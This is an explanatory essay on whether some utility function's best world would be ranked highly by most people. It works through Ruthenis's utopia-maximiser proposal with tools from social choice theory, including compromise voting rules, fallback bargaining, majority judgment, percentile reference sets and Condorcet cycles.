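# Finding a utility function whose best world most people would rate highly

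## What is such a utility function meant to achieve?

A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, with higher numbers for better states. Economists use such functions to describe what one person wants. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine many people's preferences into a collective judgement, have long asked whether a single function could represent a whole society. The question has come up again in AI research because a powerful machine built to maximise a function would push the world towards whatever state scores highest on it, and somebody would have to choose that function.

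People want different worlds, but anyone who talks of a good future for humanity assumes that most people would consider some futures good, and that "humanity" has, at least roughly, preferences that one could try to satisfy. In *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?*, Thane Ruthenis (2023) asked whether this assumption has any theoretical basis. He wants a utility function whose best world-state is "ranked as very high by the standards of most humans' preferences", and which correlates with the "agglomeration" of those preferences. Here, a world-state, or world for short, is a complete description of how the world could be, including how it unfolds over time.

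The two halves of that sentence set separate criteria, although the semicolon Ruthenis puts between them suggests that one restates the other. The rank criterion applies only to the function's best world, which must rank high in most people's own preferences. The order of all the other worlds is irrelevant. The correlation criterion applies to the whole range of worlds. To meet it, the function must tend to be high where the aggregate, a single function that combines many people's preferences, is high. A function that put a widely liked world at the top and ordered the rest at random would meet the rank criterion, but its correlation with the aggregate could be close to zero.

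### The pizza-lover and the seafood-lover

Ruthenis concedes that no world would be perfect for everyone. Some people are sadists, and a few would like everybody dead. In his main, milder example, one person loves pizza and hates seafood so much that merely knowing it exists offends them, while another loves seafood and feels the same way about pizza. They cannot both have a perfect world, because each one's would exclude the other's favourite food.

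Ruthenis argues that two people who hate each other's food can still both be "happy enough" in a world where everyone eats what tastes good to them and nobody has to deal with the food they hate. Each would still dislike the fact that the other's dishes exist, and the argument assumes that this hatred is not the core value that dominates the person's whole character. Ruthenis suspects that something similar holds well beyond food. If everyone had more resources for pursuing whatever they care about, with some limits on what people may do to one another, most people might find that world better by the whole array of their preferences. He suggests this is because people who disagree about concrete things often agree about more abstract ones, as these two agree about tasty food.

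A commenter on the post objected to "happy enough". Suppose the two parties are the commenter and a flatworm, and the options are the commenter's ideal world, the status quo, the flatworm's ideal world and a few worlds that are deliberately bad for both. The commenter would not be happy enough in the flatworm's utopia, and would not give up improving the world just because the flatworm likes it as it is. Ruthenis answered that the commenter would presumably be quite happy there compared with the deliberately bad worlds. That may be true, but it is little reassurance, since almost any world looks good compared with disasters. Whether a world ranks high depends on which worlds it is compared with, and the original formulation doesn't specify them.

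### Orderings, utility functions and optima

A person's preference ordering ranks worlds from worst to best, with ties where the person is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the two standard conditions for such an ordering. Completeness means that for any two worlds, the person likes one at least as much as the other. Transitivity means that if the person likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they also like A at least as much as C.

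Completeness and transitivity are both disputed. Completeness requires a person to have a view on, for example, whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. This is easiest to accept when the options are similar, as investment portfolios are, but entire worlds can differ in every respect at once. Many decision theorists therefore allow gaps in a person's preferences, as long as the person could fill them without breaking the other conditions. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Someone who would swap A for B, and B for C, but who strictly prefers A to C, will then pay a little to get A back, and so ends up with A again but less money.

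A utility function represents a person's ordering of worlds if it gives one world at least as high a number as another exactly when the person likes it at least as much. For a finite set of worlds, such a function exists if and only if the ordering is complete and transitive. Infinite sets require a further condition, usually some form of continuity. An optimum is a world with the highest value.

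Ruthenis's argument relies on the fact that a utility function can have many optima. He gives the stock example of a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. It would have no reason to freeze the paperclips in place, because the universe would be just as full of them if they orbited and bumped into one another. He likewise expects a utility function for human utopia to have an enormous class of optima. Even if the function never changed, people could change, make new friends and reorganise their societies without altering the world's score.

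### What the numbers carry

There are two kinds of utility numbers, and they allow different calculations. Ordinal utilities record only the order of preference. Any change to the numbers that keeps their order preserves this information, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 10, 1,000 describe the same preferences over three worlds. Averages of ordinal utilities are therefore meaningless. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an even chance of options with utilities 2 and 4, which averages 3, to an even chance of options with utilities 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the options in the same order, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5.

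Cardinal utilities also show how far apart the options are. The standard way to get them, which Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944, is to ask about lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer them either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until they do not mind which they get. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok is at 0.75 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. On a scale with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4, since each new number is four times the old one plus one. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities can be rescaled only in this way, by *u′ = au + b* with *a* greater than zero, which mathematicians call a positive affine transformation. Rescaling keeps the ratios between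 gaps the same, but we can choose the zero and the unit, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do differently for temperature.

This distinction is easy to miss. In the comments under his post, Ruthenis defended a formula that turns utilities into probabilities by exponentiating them, arguing that any order-preserving change leaves a utility function unchanged. A reader pointed out that this is false for von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, since exponentiation is not affine. Ruthenis agreed and explained that in his intended version, a logarithm later cancels the exponential.

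But cardinal utilities of this sort exist only for people whose choices between lotteries obey certain axioms. Actual people often break one of them, Independence, under which any part two lotteries share should make no difference to the choice between them. The economist Maurice Allais found a famous case. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. When the 66 per cent chance of $2,400 is removed from both options, many of the same people prefer the remaining 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to the remaining 34 per cent chance of $2,400, and no cardinal utility function fits both choices.

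There is a further limit, and it matters more for a function that is supposed to speak for many people. Each person's zero and unit are arbitrary, so nothing in the numbers connects one person's scale to another's. Two travellers may both put Bangkok at 0.75, while for one of them the scale runs from living hell to a dream come true and for the other from bad to quite bad. The food example shows what this does to a sum. Suppose there are four worlds, and give the two people some invented utilities:

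| World | Pizza-lover | Seafood-lover | Sum | Sum with the pizza-lover's numbers times ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only pizza exists | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Both exist, everyone chooses | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Neither exists | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Only seafood exists | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the original numbers, the world of free choice has the largest sum of utilities. Multiplying the pizza-lover's utilities by ten gives the all-pizza world the largest sum, without changing the pizza-lover's preferences or which gambles they would take. Free choice ranks second for both people under either set of numbers.

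The rank criterion needs only orderings, while a sum of utilities needs cardinal numbers and a common unit across people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, each person's scale can be shifted by a different constant, because that adds the same total to every world, but any stretching must be by the same factor for everybody. Kenneth Arrow, whose work founded modern social choice theory, held that comparisons of utility between people have no meaning, in which case the sum has none either. The correlation criterion refers to an aggregate, so it has the same requirements as that aggregate.

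The rank criterion uses only the order in which people place worlds, so it is a proxy for whether they would be "happy enough", which is a cardinal idea. An ordering cannot show whether second place is nearly as good as first or barely better than last. Suppose that hatred of the other's food did dominate both characters, the case Ruthenis sets aside. Each person would then prefer the world with neither food to the world of free choice, and would rank it second. The world with neither food would then rank as high as free choice did before, even though both people might be miserable there.

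### Four hopes for one function

Ruthenis hopes that four things could be true of a single function built from the product of individual utilities. It would be what humanity as a whole has very roughly been maximising throughout its history. It might also be what we would get from coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Most individuals would rank its maximum highly. And one could give it to a single-minded optimiser and be content with the result. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may lend little support to the others.

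Ruthenis is least sure of the historical claim. Power has always been uneven, and whoever holds it pushes the world towards their own tastes. He suggests that these deviations may cancel out. For example, if pizza-lovers rule for one century and seafood-lovers for the next, both leave the world with more tasty food. He concedes that the noise could be large enough to make this view of history useless. The rank criterion doesn't depend on the historical claim, because a world that most people would rate highly may exist even if history has never headed towards it. If the powerful have had similar tastes for long enough, history could even have been heading towards a world that most people would rate poorly.

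The claim about extrapolated wishes concerns what people would want after reflection. Ruthenis states the ranking claim in terms of most humans' preferences, but doesn't specify whether these are their current preferences or improved ones. If reflection changes people's minds a great deal, a utility function could satisfy either claim and fail the other.

The claim about the optimiser is the most demanding. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2022) described the relevant kind of machine: a mind with one built-in final goal that nothing it learns can alter, and an outermost loop that directs every other ability towards that goal. nostalgebraist calls this a wrapper structure, doubts that human minds have it, and thinks that minds which do have it are inevitably hard to align with human interests. People's goals change over their lives, often in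 ways they welcome, whereas a wrapper would try to prevent any change to its own goal. Ruthenis thinks that the right function would make such a mind desirable anyway, mainly as a safety net that limits how bad things can get, and he points to the enormous class of optima as room for people and societies to develop. That room answers the worry that the world would be frozen, but it does less to answer the worry that the goal would be, because people may come to value things that the function, fixed beforehand, scores badly. The ranking claim alone would not make the optimiser safe either, because a world that most people rank near the top can still be dreadful for the rest, whom the safety net would not protect.

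### Both criteria in symbols

Let there be *n* people, and let *U* be the candidate function, the utility function under examination. Choose a reference set *R* of worlds for comparison, with weights *μ* that add up to one. For a world *x*, let *tᵢ(x)* be the weighted share of the reference set that person *i* strictly prefers to *x*. A share of zero means that nothing in the set beats *x* for that person. The rank criterion is then:

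for every optimum *x\** of *U*, the number of people *i* with *tᵢ(x\*) ≤ d* is at least *q*.

Here *d* is the depth, how far down a person's ordering a world may stand and still count as high, and *q* is the quota, the number of people who must place it that high. The condition covers every optimum because a maximiser of *U* has no reason to pick one of them over another. With *W* for the aggregate, the correlation criterion is:

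*corr(U, W) ≥ c*, computed over the worlds in *R* with weights *μ*.

Ruthenis does not say how strong the correlation should be, so *c* could be any positive number. His sentence also leaves open the quota, the depth, the reference set and the aggregate, each of which can change the verdict. If the four food worlds have equal weights and the quota is both people, no world passes at a depth of zero, and only free choice passes at a depth of one quarter. If *W* is the original sum in the table and *U* is the same sum with the pizza-lover's numbers multiplied by ten, the correlation between them is about 0.53, and the optimum of *U* is the all-pizza world, which the seafood-lover ranks last.

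## When does a world count as ranked highly by most people?

Suppose *n* people each rank the same finite list of worlds from best to worst, without ties. A world counts as ranked highly by most people if at least *q* of the *n* people place it among their top *r*. This is the rank criterion with the quota *q* given as a number of people and the depth *r* as a place in the ranking. If all worlds have equal weight, it agrees with the version that uses shares. For example, the second of four worlds has one world above it, so second place corresponds to a depth of one quarter.

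"Most" might mean just over half or 99 in 100, and "highly" might mean first place or anywhere in the upper half. Counting more places as high brings in more supporters, but their support means less. *Compromise Rules Revisited* (Merlin, Özkal Sanver and Sanver, 2018) describes this as a trade-off between the quantity and quality of support. The plurality rule, under which the option with the most first places wins, gives weight only to quality. With five candidates, it can elect one whom 21 per cent of voters rank first and the other 79 per cent rank last.

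### Going down the rankings

A compromise rule starts from everyone's first choices and goes down the rankings until some option has enough supporters. James W. Bucklin suggested an early one, and a handful of US states used variants of it in the first half of the twentieth century. These variants counted voters' second choices, and sometimes their third, to reach a majority. Murat Sertel's majoritarian compromise, from 1986, makes the idea precise. It finds the smallest number k such that a majority of voters rank some option among their top k. If several options meet that condition, it picks the one that the most voters rank in their top k.

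In *Fallback Bargaining*, Brams and Kilgour (2001) replaced the majority with unanimity. The bargainers fall back together from their first choices to their second and so on, until they all accept some option. This makes the least satisfied bargainer as satisfied as possible, but it can pass over an option that a majority ranks first. Brams and Kilgour also generalised the procedure to any quota *q*. The q-approval compromise is the option that gets *q* supporters at the smallest depth, with ties again going to the option with more supporters. A quota of one gives the plurality rule, a majority quota gives Sertel's rule, and a quota of all the bargainers gives fallback bargaining.

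Merlin and colleagues have an example with ten voters and four options. Four voters rank the options a, b, c, d, from best to worst. Three rank them b, c, d, a. Two rank them c, d, a, b, and one ranks them d, a, b, c. Each option then has this many supporters:

| Option | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| b | 3 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| c | 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| d | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

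Option a leads at depth 1 with four supporters, b at depth 2 with seven, and c at depth 3 with nine. So a wins with any quota up to four, b wins with a quota of five to seven, and c wins with a quota of eight or nine. With a quota of ten, no option qualifies before depth 4, because each is somebody's last choice, and at depth 4 all four win.

Compromise rules choose whatever does best, so they always return something. The rank criterion sets a fixed threshold, which several worlds may meet, or none. With a quota of five and a depth of 2, options a, b and c all pass, but with a quota of eight at the same depth, nothing passes. The criterion also ignores how low the remaining voters rank an option. Option c passes with a quota of nine and a depth of 3, even though the tenth voter ranks it last.

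The result can also depend on whether a majority means half of the voters or more than half. Diss, Gassi and Moyouwou (2022), in *Social acceptability and the majoritarian compromise rule*, use half. In their example, four voters rank the options a, b, c, d; c, a, b, d; b, d, a, c; and b, a, d, c. Option b wins because two voters put it first. If a majority had to be more than half, second places would also be counted, and a and b would tie with three supporters each. With an odd number of voters, the two definitions agree. Polat (2013), in *Median Rule and Majoritarian Compromise*, proved that in this case Sertel's rule selects the same options as a rule that selects the best median rank, if both break ties in the same way.

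Diss and colleagues compare Sertel's rule with a fixed standard called social acceptability, which Mahajne and Volij introduced in 2018. An option is socially acceptable if at least as many people rank it in the top half as in the bottom half. With an even number of options, Sertel's rule always picks a socially acceptable one. With an odd number, it can fail to do so once there are enough voters, because the count may stop at the middle place, which belongs to neither half, and the winner may be an option that more people rank below the middle than above it.

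### Compromises without a fixed quota

İpek Özkal Sanver and Remzi Sanver proposed in 2004 to keep every reasonable compromise instead of fixing a quota in advance. Going further down the rankings is worthwhile only if it brings in more supporters, so they call a depth efficient if the best-supported option at that depth has more supporters than any option has at a smaller depth. An efficient compromise is an option with the most supporters at some efficient depth. These are exactly the options that win as q-approval compromises for some quota.

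This standard is easy to meet. In the ten-voter example, the highest support rises from 4 to 7 to 9 to 10 as depth goes from 1 to 4, so every depth is efficient, and all four options are efficient compromises. Option d qualifies only because every voter counts as supporting every option at depth 4. It has no more supporters than c at any depth, and nine of the ten voters prefer c to d.

The set of efficient compromises can also exclude options that look like natural compromises. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. A Borda winner is the option with the most points when each voter gives zero points to their last choice, one to the next one up, and so on. Merlin and colleagues proved that with four or more options, neither the Condorcet winner nor the Borda winner has to be an efficient compromise. If there is only one efficient compromise,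 it is the Borda winner, but the Condorcet winner can be a different option.

They give an example with 100 voters and six options. Option c is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner, but it's the runner-up at every depth that matters:

| Depth | Supporters of c | Best-supported option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | a, with 19 |
| 2 | 35 | b, with 36 |
| 3 | 52 | d, with 53 |
| 4 | 68 | e, with 69 |
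| 5 | 90 | f, with 100 |

An option's Borda score is the sum of its supporters over these five depths, so c wins the Borda count with 263 points even though it doesn't lead at any depth. At depth 3, c would pass the rank criterion with a quota of 52 and fail with a quota of 53. It would be odd to give that one voter much weight, so a candidate function whose optimum narrowly misses one combination of quota and depth may still be worth checking at others. The proofs use populations in which the possible rankings are almost equally common. They show that such conflicts can occur, but not how often.

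### From places to percentiles

Nobody could write down a ranking of all possible worlds, and there may be infinitely many of them, so a world's depth in a ranking has to be a share of a weighted reference set. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) uses the same kind of share to measure how strongly a process has steered the world towards what it prefers. The share is the number of outcomes at least as high in the process's preference ordering as the one it achieved, divided by the number of possible outcomes. For example, the second-best of eight outcomes gets a share of two eighths. If there are too many outcomes to count, a measure that assigns weights to regions of the outcome space replaces the counting.

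Yudkowsky's share includes outcomes exactly as good as the one achieved, whereas *tᵢ(x)* includes only worlds that person *i* strictly prefers to *x*. The difference matters for someone who is indifferent between all worlds. Their *tᵢ* is zero everywhere, so they count as a supporter of every world. With Yudkowsky's share, they would have a share of one everywhere and support no world. If half the population were indifferent, every world would meet a quota of half under *tᵢ*, but under Yudkowsky's share a world would need support from everyone else.

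### Which worlds belong in the comparison

Suppose the reference set contains every physically possible arrangement of matter, with equal weights. Presumably almost none of these arrangements contain life. If inhabited worlds make up less than one per cent of the set, anyone who prefers every inhabited world to a lifeless one will rank them all in their top one per cent. A dreary world would then count as highly ranked, just as a wonderful one would. An inhabited world could fail only if people considered it worse than no life at all.

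Yudkowsky's own illustration has the same feature. He points out that anyone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need vastly more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. But a very dull play would also beat nearly all the reorderings, because nearly all of them are gibberish. Choosing a smaller depth helps only if it is much smaller than the share of worlds that are inhabited, and nobody knows that share.

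One remedy is to give more weight to more likely worlds. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces counting with a default probability distribution, which describes what we would expect if we did nothing or took some default action. The share of outcomes at least as good as a given one then becomes the probability of doing at least as well by default. A commenter objected that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so how remarkable that result is depends on the setting.

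Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, use likelihood weights of this kind to ask how hard it is to reach a near-best future. They consider the futures that humanity could achieve if it survives, and weight them by how likely they would be without any serious, coordinated effort to promote the best outcome. A "best feasible future" is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Lifeless arrangements of matter no longer make up most of the set, so an ordinary inhabited future has to be better than other inhabited futures to reach a high percentile.

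But the same problem can arise among better worlds, because a powerful optimiser could bring about worlds that would be extremely unlikely without it. If the weights describe what would happen without the optimiser, all of these worlds together have almost no weight. Anyone who prefers them to typical futures will have all of them in their top percentile, so the rank criterion cannot separate a pleasant world from the best one the optimiser could have made. Ranking only worlds the optimiser could bring about gives a harder test, but it requires new weights, because knowing that a world is achievable does not tell us how much it should count.

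A much simpler reference set contains only the status quo, the world as it would continue without intervention. A person's *tᵢ(x)* is then one if they prefer the status quo to *x*, and zero otherwise. Any depth below one gives the same result, and the criterion becomes a vote on whether *x* is at least as good as the status quo. People know more about the present than about any other world, and they don't need probabilities to vote.

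This bar is low, though, for anyone who thinks the present is bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with very different moral views think it is. A cosmopolitan can point to the millions of children who die every year from easily preventable diseases, and many religious people think that most of humanity follows the wrong faith. People with such views could prefer many mediocre worlds to this one. The bar is also higher for people who are doing well now than for people who are doing badly.

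The status quo may be more useful when added to the set of feasible futures. Brams and Kilgour let bargainers mark the point in their rankings below which they would prefer no agreement, and if the rankings conflict enough, this "impasse" becomes the outcome. Similarly, a person could count as a supporter of a world only if it is within the required depth of their ranking and no worse for them than the status quo. A world would then not gain supporters merely because most of the feasible alternatives are dreadful.

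### Every optimum has to pass

If a function has several optima, we could require all of them to rank highly or only one. If one were enough, a function that gives every world the same value would pass whenever any world ranked highly, because every world is one of its optima. But a machine that maximised this function could do anything.

Diss and colleagues are equally strict about voting rules. A rule satisfies social acceptability only if every option it selects is socially acceptable, whatever the voters' rankings are. The ten-voter example shows why ties matter. Fallback bargaining returns all four options, so somebody who picked a winner at random might end up with d, which nine voters like less than c.

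If a utility function has several best worlds, one that most people rate highly would be enough if people could choose among them. But the criterion would then have to apply to the function and the method of choosing together. A real machine may also fall slightly short of the maximum, so a cautious criterion would require most people to rate highly every world whose value is within some margin of the highest.

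### High rank, low value

Suppose there are a million equally weighted worlds, and a person's utility for each world is one divided by its rank. The world in 10,000th place is in the top one per cent, but its utility is only 0.01 per cent of the best world's. If the worlds kept the same order but their utilities fell in equal steps from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst, the world in 10,000th place would have 99 per cent of the best world's utility.

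Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to take steep curves seriously. The value of a future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, so a very low score on one of them makes the overall value low. In their toy model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile, which stands in for the best feasible future here, has a value of 0.48. A future better than three quarters of the alternatives therefore achieves about 7 per cent of what is feasible, and a future has to be in roughly the top 1.5 per cent to achieve half.

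These numbers depend on the assumption that the factors multiply. If they added up instead, a single bad factor would remove only its own part of the total. Moorhouse and MacAskill also judge futures by a moral view, and people's own preferences may be less sensitive to a single flaw. Still, a depth of one per cent sounds strict, and whether it guarantees much depends on how value changes with rank, which can't be worked out from rankings alone.

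### A minimum share of the best

We could replace the depth with a minimum share of the value that each person could hope for. Let *bᵢ* be person *i*'s best feasible world, let *z* be a world that serves as the zero point for everyone, and let *s* be the required share. A world *x* then passes if at least *q* people satisfy:

*(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(z)) / (uᵢ(bᵢ) − uᵢ(z)) ≥ s*

The left side stays the same if we add a constant to a person's utilities or multiply them by a positive number, so the condition needs cardinal utilities but no common unit across people. In the example where utility is one divided by rank, if *z* has a utility of about zero, a share of one half would admit only the top two worlds.

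Moorhouse and MacAskill set the value of extinction at zero. They call a future "mostly-great" if it has at least 50 per cent of the value of a best feasible future, and "near-best" if it has at least 90 per cent. For a person who prefers survival to extinction, at least 50 per cent means that they like the world at least as much as a 50-50 gamble between their best feasible world and extinction.

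Using the worst world in the reference set as the zero point makes the results too sensitive to that world's utility. A similar idea caused trouble in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, where adding one made-up terrible outcome changed all the results. Suppose the worst world has a utility of 0, the world we are testing has 4 and the best has 10, so the tested world has 40 per cent of the best value. Adding a world with a utility of −90 raises that share to 94 per cent, although nobody likes the tested world any better. Using extinction as the zero point avoids this, but it fails for the few people who would like everybody dead. Their best feasible world may be extinction itself, in which case the formula divides by zero.

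How hard it is for a world to reach the required share of the best value depends heavily on the utilities. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss views on which value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use. On such a view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what is feasible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Most people's choices between gambles probably don't fit such a view. Anyone who would choose a happy world confined to the solar system over a coin toss between something far grander and extinction gives that happy world at least half of the best value. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that their own, more pessimistic conclusion isn't intuitively obvious.

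### Grades

People could also grade worlds directly, on a common scale of words such as "very good", as in Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki's majority judgment. According to Merlin and colleagues, each voter grades every option, and the option with the highest median grade wins. If two options tie, the method repeatedly removes one median grade from each until one has a higher median.

This tie-break can put strong support ahead of broad support. Polat describes it as the same as the tie-break in Sertel's rule, but the procedure Merlin and colleagues describe can give a different winner. Suppose one world gets four "excellent" grades, two "good" and three "poor", while another gets seven "good" and two "poor". Both have a median of "good". Under Sertel's tie-break, the second world would win because seven people rate it at least "good", compared with six for the first. But once we remove two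 median grades from each, the first world has a median of "excellent" and wins.

The rank criterion could require at least *q* people to grade every optimum "good" or better. Grades don't formally depend on a reference set, so adding a million lifeless worlds wouldn't change them. A person who thinks all the available worlds are bad can also say so, which a ranking doesn't allow. But the grades have to mean roughly the same thing to everyone, and people may still have particular alternatives in mind when they call a world good.

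A French website, LaPrimaire.org, used majority judgment in December 2016 to select a candidate for the following year's presidential election. Charlotte Marchandise won, and 50.64 per cent of the 32,685 participants gave her the grade "very good". Her median grade would have been the same if all the other participants had given her the lowest grade.

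## Does a world that most people rank highly always exist?

Whether any world meets the rank criterion depends on how people's rankings relate to one another, and in the worst case very little is certain. Merlin and colleagues give the exact guarantee, which they derive from a theorem by Brams and Kilgour. With *n* people and *m* worlds, some world is certain to have at least *q* supporters at depth *r* if and only if

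*r ≥ ⌊(m(q − 1) + n) / n⌋*,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

The proof is a counting argument. Each person has *r* places in their top *r*, so *n* people have *nr* places in total. If every world had at most *q* − 1 supporters, the *m* worlds could fill at most *m(q − 1)* places. So if *nr* is larger than *m(q − 1)*, some world must have at least *q* supporters. The formula gives the smallest whole number *r* for which this is guaranteed.

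At any smaller depth, it is possible that no world reaches the quota. Suppose that *nr* is at most *m(q − 1)* and that the worlds are arranged in a circle. Let the first person's top *r* be any *r* neighbouring worlds, the second person's the next *r*, and so on, going round the circle as often as necessary. Then the numbers of supporters of any two worlds differ by at most one. The average number of supporters per world is *nr/m*, which is at most *q* − 1, so no world reaches the quota.

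With 12 worlds, three people and a quota of two, the formula gives a depth of 5. At depth 4, the three people could have separate sets of four favourites. At depth 5, their lists have 15 places in total but there are only 12 worlds, so at least one world must be on two people's lists.

In a large population, the guaranteed depth as a share of all worlds is almost the same as the quota. A quota of 90 per cent therefore guarantees very little, only that some world is in the top 90 per cent, or outside the bottom tenth, for 90 per cent of people. A world picked at random has a 90 per cent chance of being in any given person's top 90 per cent. So on average 90 per cent of people place a world in their top 90 per cent, and some world must do at least as well as the average. The same argument works for infinite reference sets with weights.

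### Two opposed camps

Few populations have tastes spread evenly around a circle, but a more familiar conflict is just as bad for a majority quota. Suppose half of the people rank *m* worlds in one order and the other half rank them in reverse. A world in place *k* for one camp is in place *m* + 1 − *k* for the other, so its two places add up to *m* + 1. If it were in the top half for both camps, its places would add up to at most *m*, so no world is in both top halves. A quota above half needs supporters from both camps, so no world is in the top half of enough people's rankings to meet it. This holds for any *m*, so adding more worlds doesn't help.

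If one camp's top half of worlds is the other's bottom half, no world is in the top half for both, even if the camps agree on the order within each half. The pizza-lover and the seafood-lover avoid this problem because both rank the world of free choice second out of four.

If the camps are unequal, a small change in the quota can change the result sharply. Suppose 60 per cent of people are in one camp and 40 per cent are in the other. The larger camp's favourite world meets any quota up to 60 per cent at a depth of one place, even though the smaller camp ranks it last. If the quota is 61 per cent, only worlds near the middle of both rankings are left.

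### If rankings were random

These bad cases need people's rankings to conflict in a particular way. Suppose instead, purely for illustration, that each person ranks the worlds in a random order, independently of everyone else. For ten people, the chance that at least nine have a given world in their top one per cent is

*10 × 0.01⁹ × 0.99 + 0.01¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷*.

We would therefore need about 10¹⁷ worlds to expect one that passes. More generally, let *s* be the quota as a share of the population and *d* the depth as a share of the worlds, with *s* larger than *d*. The number of worlds needed is then roughly *exp(n · D(s‖d))*, where

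*D(s‖d) = s ln(s/d) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − d))*.

The relative entropy *D* measures how far the required support *s* is from a random world's average support *d*. For a quota of 90 per cent and a depth of one per cent, *D* is about 3.82. With eight billion people, the number of worlds needed is a one followed by about 13 billion zeros.

But the number of possible worlds also grows exponentially, since *k* yes-or-no facts allow 2*ᵏ* different descriptions of a world. About 5.5 facts per person would give us enough worlds. That is 44 billion facts, or 5.5 gigabytes, and a complete description of a world would contain vastly more. Even unanimity would need only about 6.6 facts per person. So if rankings were random and independent, some world would almost certainly rank extremely high for nearly everyone.

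But people's rankings probably aren't random. If they were, moving a single pebble could turn a person's best world into their worst. People don't care about most details, and worlds that differ only in those details shouldn't count separately. This makes the effective number of worlds much smaller, though each person may well care about more than six facts.

Independence between people is harder to defend, since it implies that giving one person what they want makes it no harder to satisfy anyone else. That is false of anything people compete for, though it may be roughly true of the music they listen to through headphones. Crès and Tvede (2025), in *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, mention the example of self-interested people dividing a cake. If there are *n* people and all divisions have equal weight, each person gets more than a fraction *t* of the cake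 in a share *(1 − t)ⁿ⁻¹* of the divisions. In a large population, a division is therefore in someone's top one per cent only if their slice is at least about 4.6 times the average, and at most about 22 per cent of people can have slices that big.

There are infinitely many ways to divide the cake, but none that 90 per cent of people would rank in their top one per cent. Everyone ranks equal slices in about their top 37 per cent. If a tenth of the people get nothing and the rest get equal slices, the other 90 per cent rank that division in about their top 33 per cent. This is much better than the worst case, but much worse than we would expect if people's rankings were independent. How highly most people can rank the same world depends on how far their wishes compete, so the number of possible worlds alone doesn't determine it.

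### Majority votes and cycles

Social choice theorists have studied many kinds of structure in people's preferences. Their best-known results are about whether some option is unbeaten in votes between pairs of options, meaning that no other option would get enough votes to replace it.

In the simplest case, the options lie on a line. Preferences are single-peaked if each person has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the median voter's favourite then wins a majority vote against any alternative. For example, the median voter and everyone whose favourite lies further right prefer the median voter's favourite to any alternative on its left.

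The median voter's favourite can still rank poorly. Suppose that the reference set is spread evenly along the line and people prefer worlds closer to their favourite. If 49 per cent of people have their favourite at one end, 49 per cent at the other end and 2 per cent in the middle, the middle world beats any other in a majority vote. But the 98 per cent at the ends each prefer half of the reference set to the middle world.

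When the options don't lie along a line, majority preferences can go round in a circle, known as a Condorcet cycle. *Majority rule in the absence of a majority* (Nehring and Pivato, 2013) gives an example in which 40 per cent of people rank three options a, b, c from best to worst, 35 per cent rank them b, c, a, and 25 per cent rank them c, a, b. Then 65 per cent prefer a to b, 75 per cent prefer b to c, and 60 per cent prefer c to a. These majority preferences are not transitive, so no utility function can represent them.

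The probability of a cycle also depends on whether voters choose their rankings independently. If they choose at random and independently, it does not shrink to zero as the number of voters grows. *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (2020) analyses a model with three candidates in which a set of rankings is more probable the more alike the rankings are, and a parameter β sets the strength of this effect. When β is above 3/4, the probability that some candidate beats both others tends to one as the number of voters grows.

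*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proved that with more than one dimension, cycles generally cover virtually the whole space of options. A chain of majority votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other, including one that everyone likes less than some alternative. The proof assumes only that each person has a continuous utility function and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. Exceptions require extremely restrictive conditions.

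The theorem shows that such chains exist, but it doesn't show that voters are likely to follow them. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, argue that voting on a space of options tends strongly towards the centre. They measure this tendency with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the voters' favourite points on either side. The smaller the yolk, the harder it is for someone who controls the order of votes to steer the outcome away from the centre.

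### Requiring more than a majority

An option is easier to defend if a challenger needs more votes to replace it. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, worked out exactly how many votes are needed to ensure that some option is always unbeaten. He assumed that the options form a compact and convex set with *k* dimensions, so that the set is closed and bounded and includes every point between any two of its members. He also assumed that people's preferences are continuous and convex. Convexity here means that if someone likes two options at least as much as a third, they also like everything between the two at least as much as the third. If a challenger needs *v* of the *n* votes, every population with such preferences has an unbeaten option if and only if

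*v > n · k/(k + 1)*.

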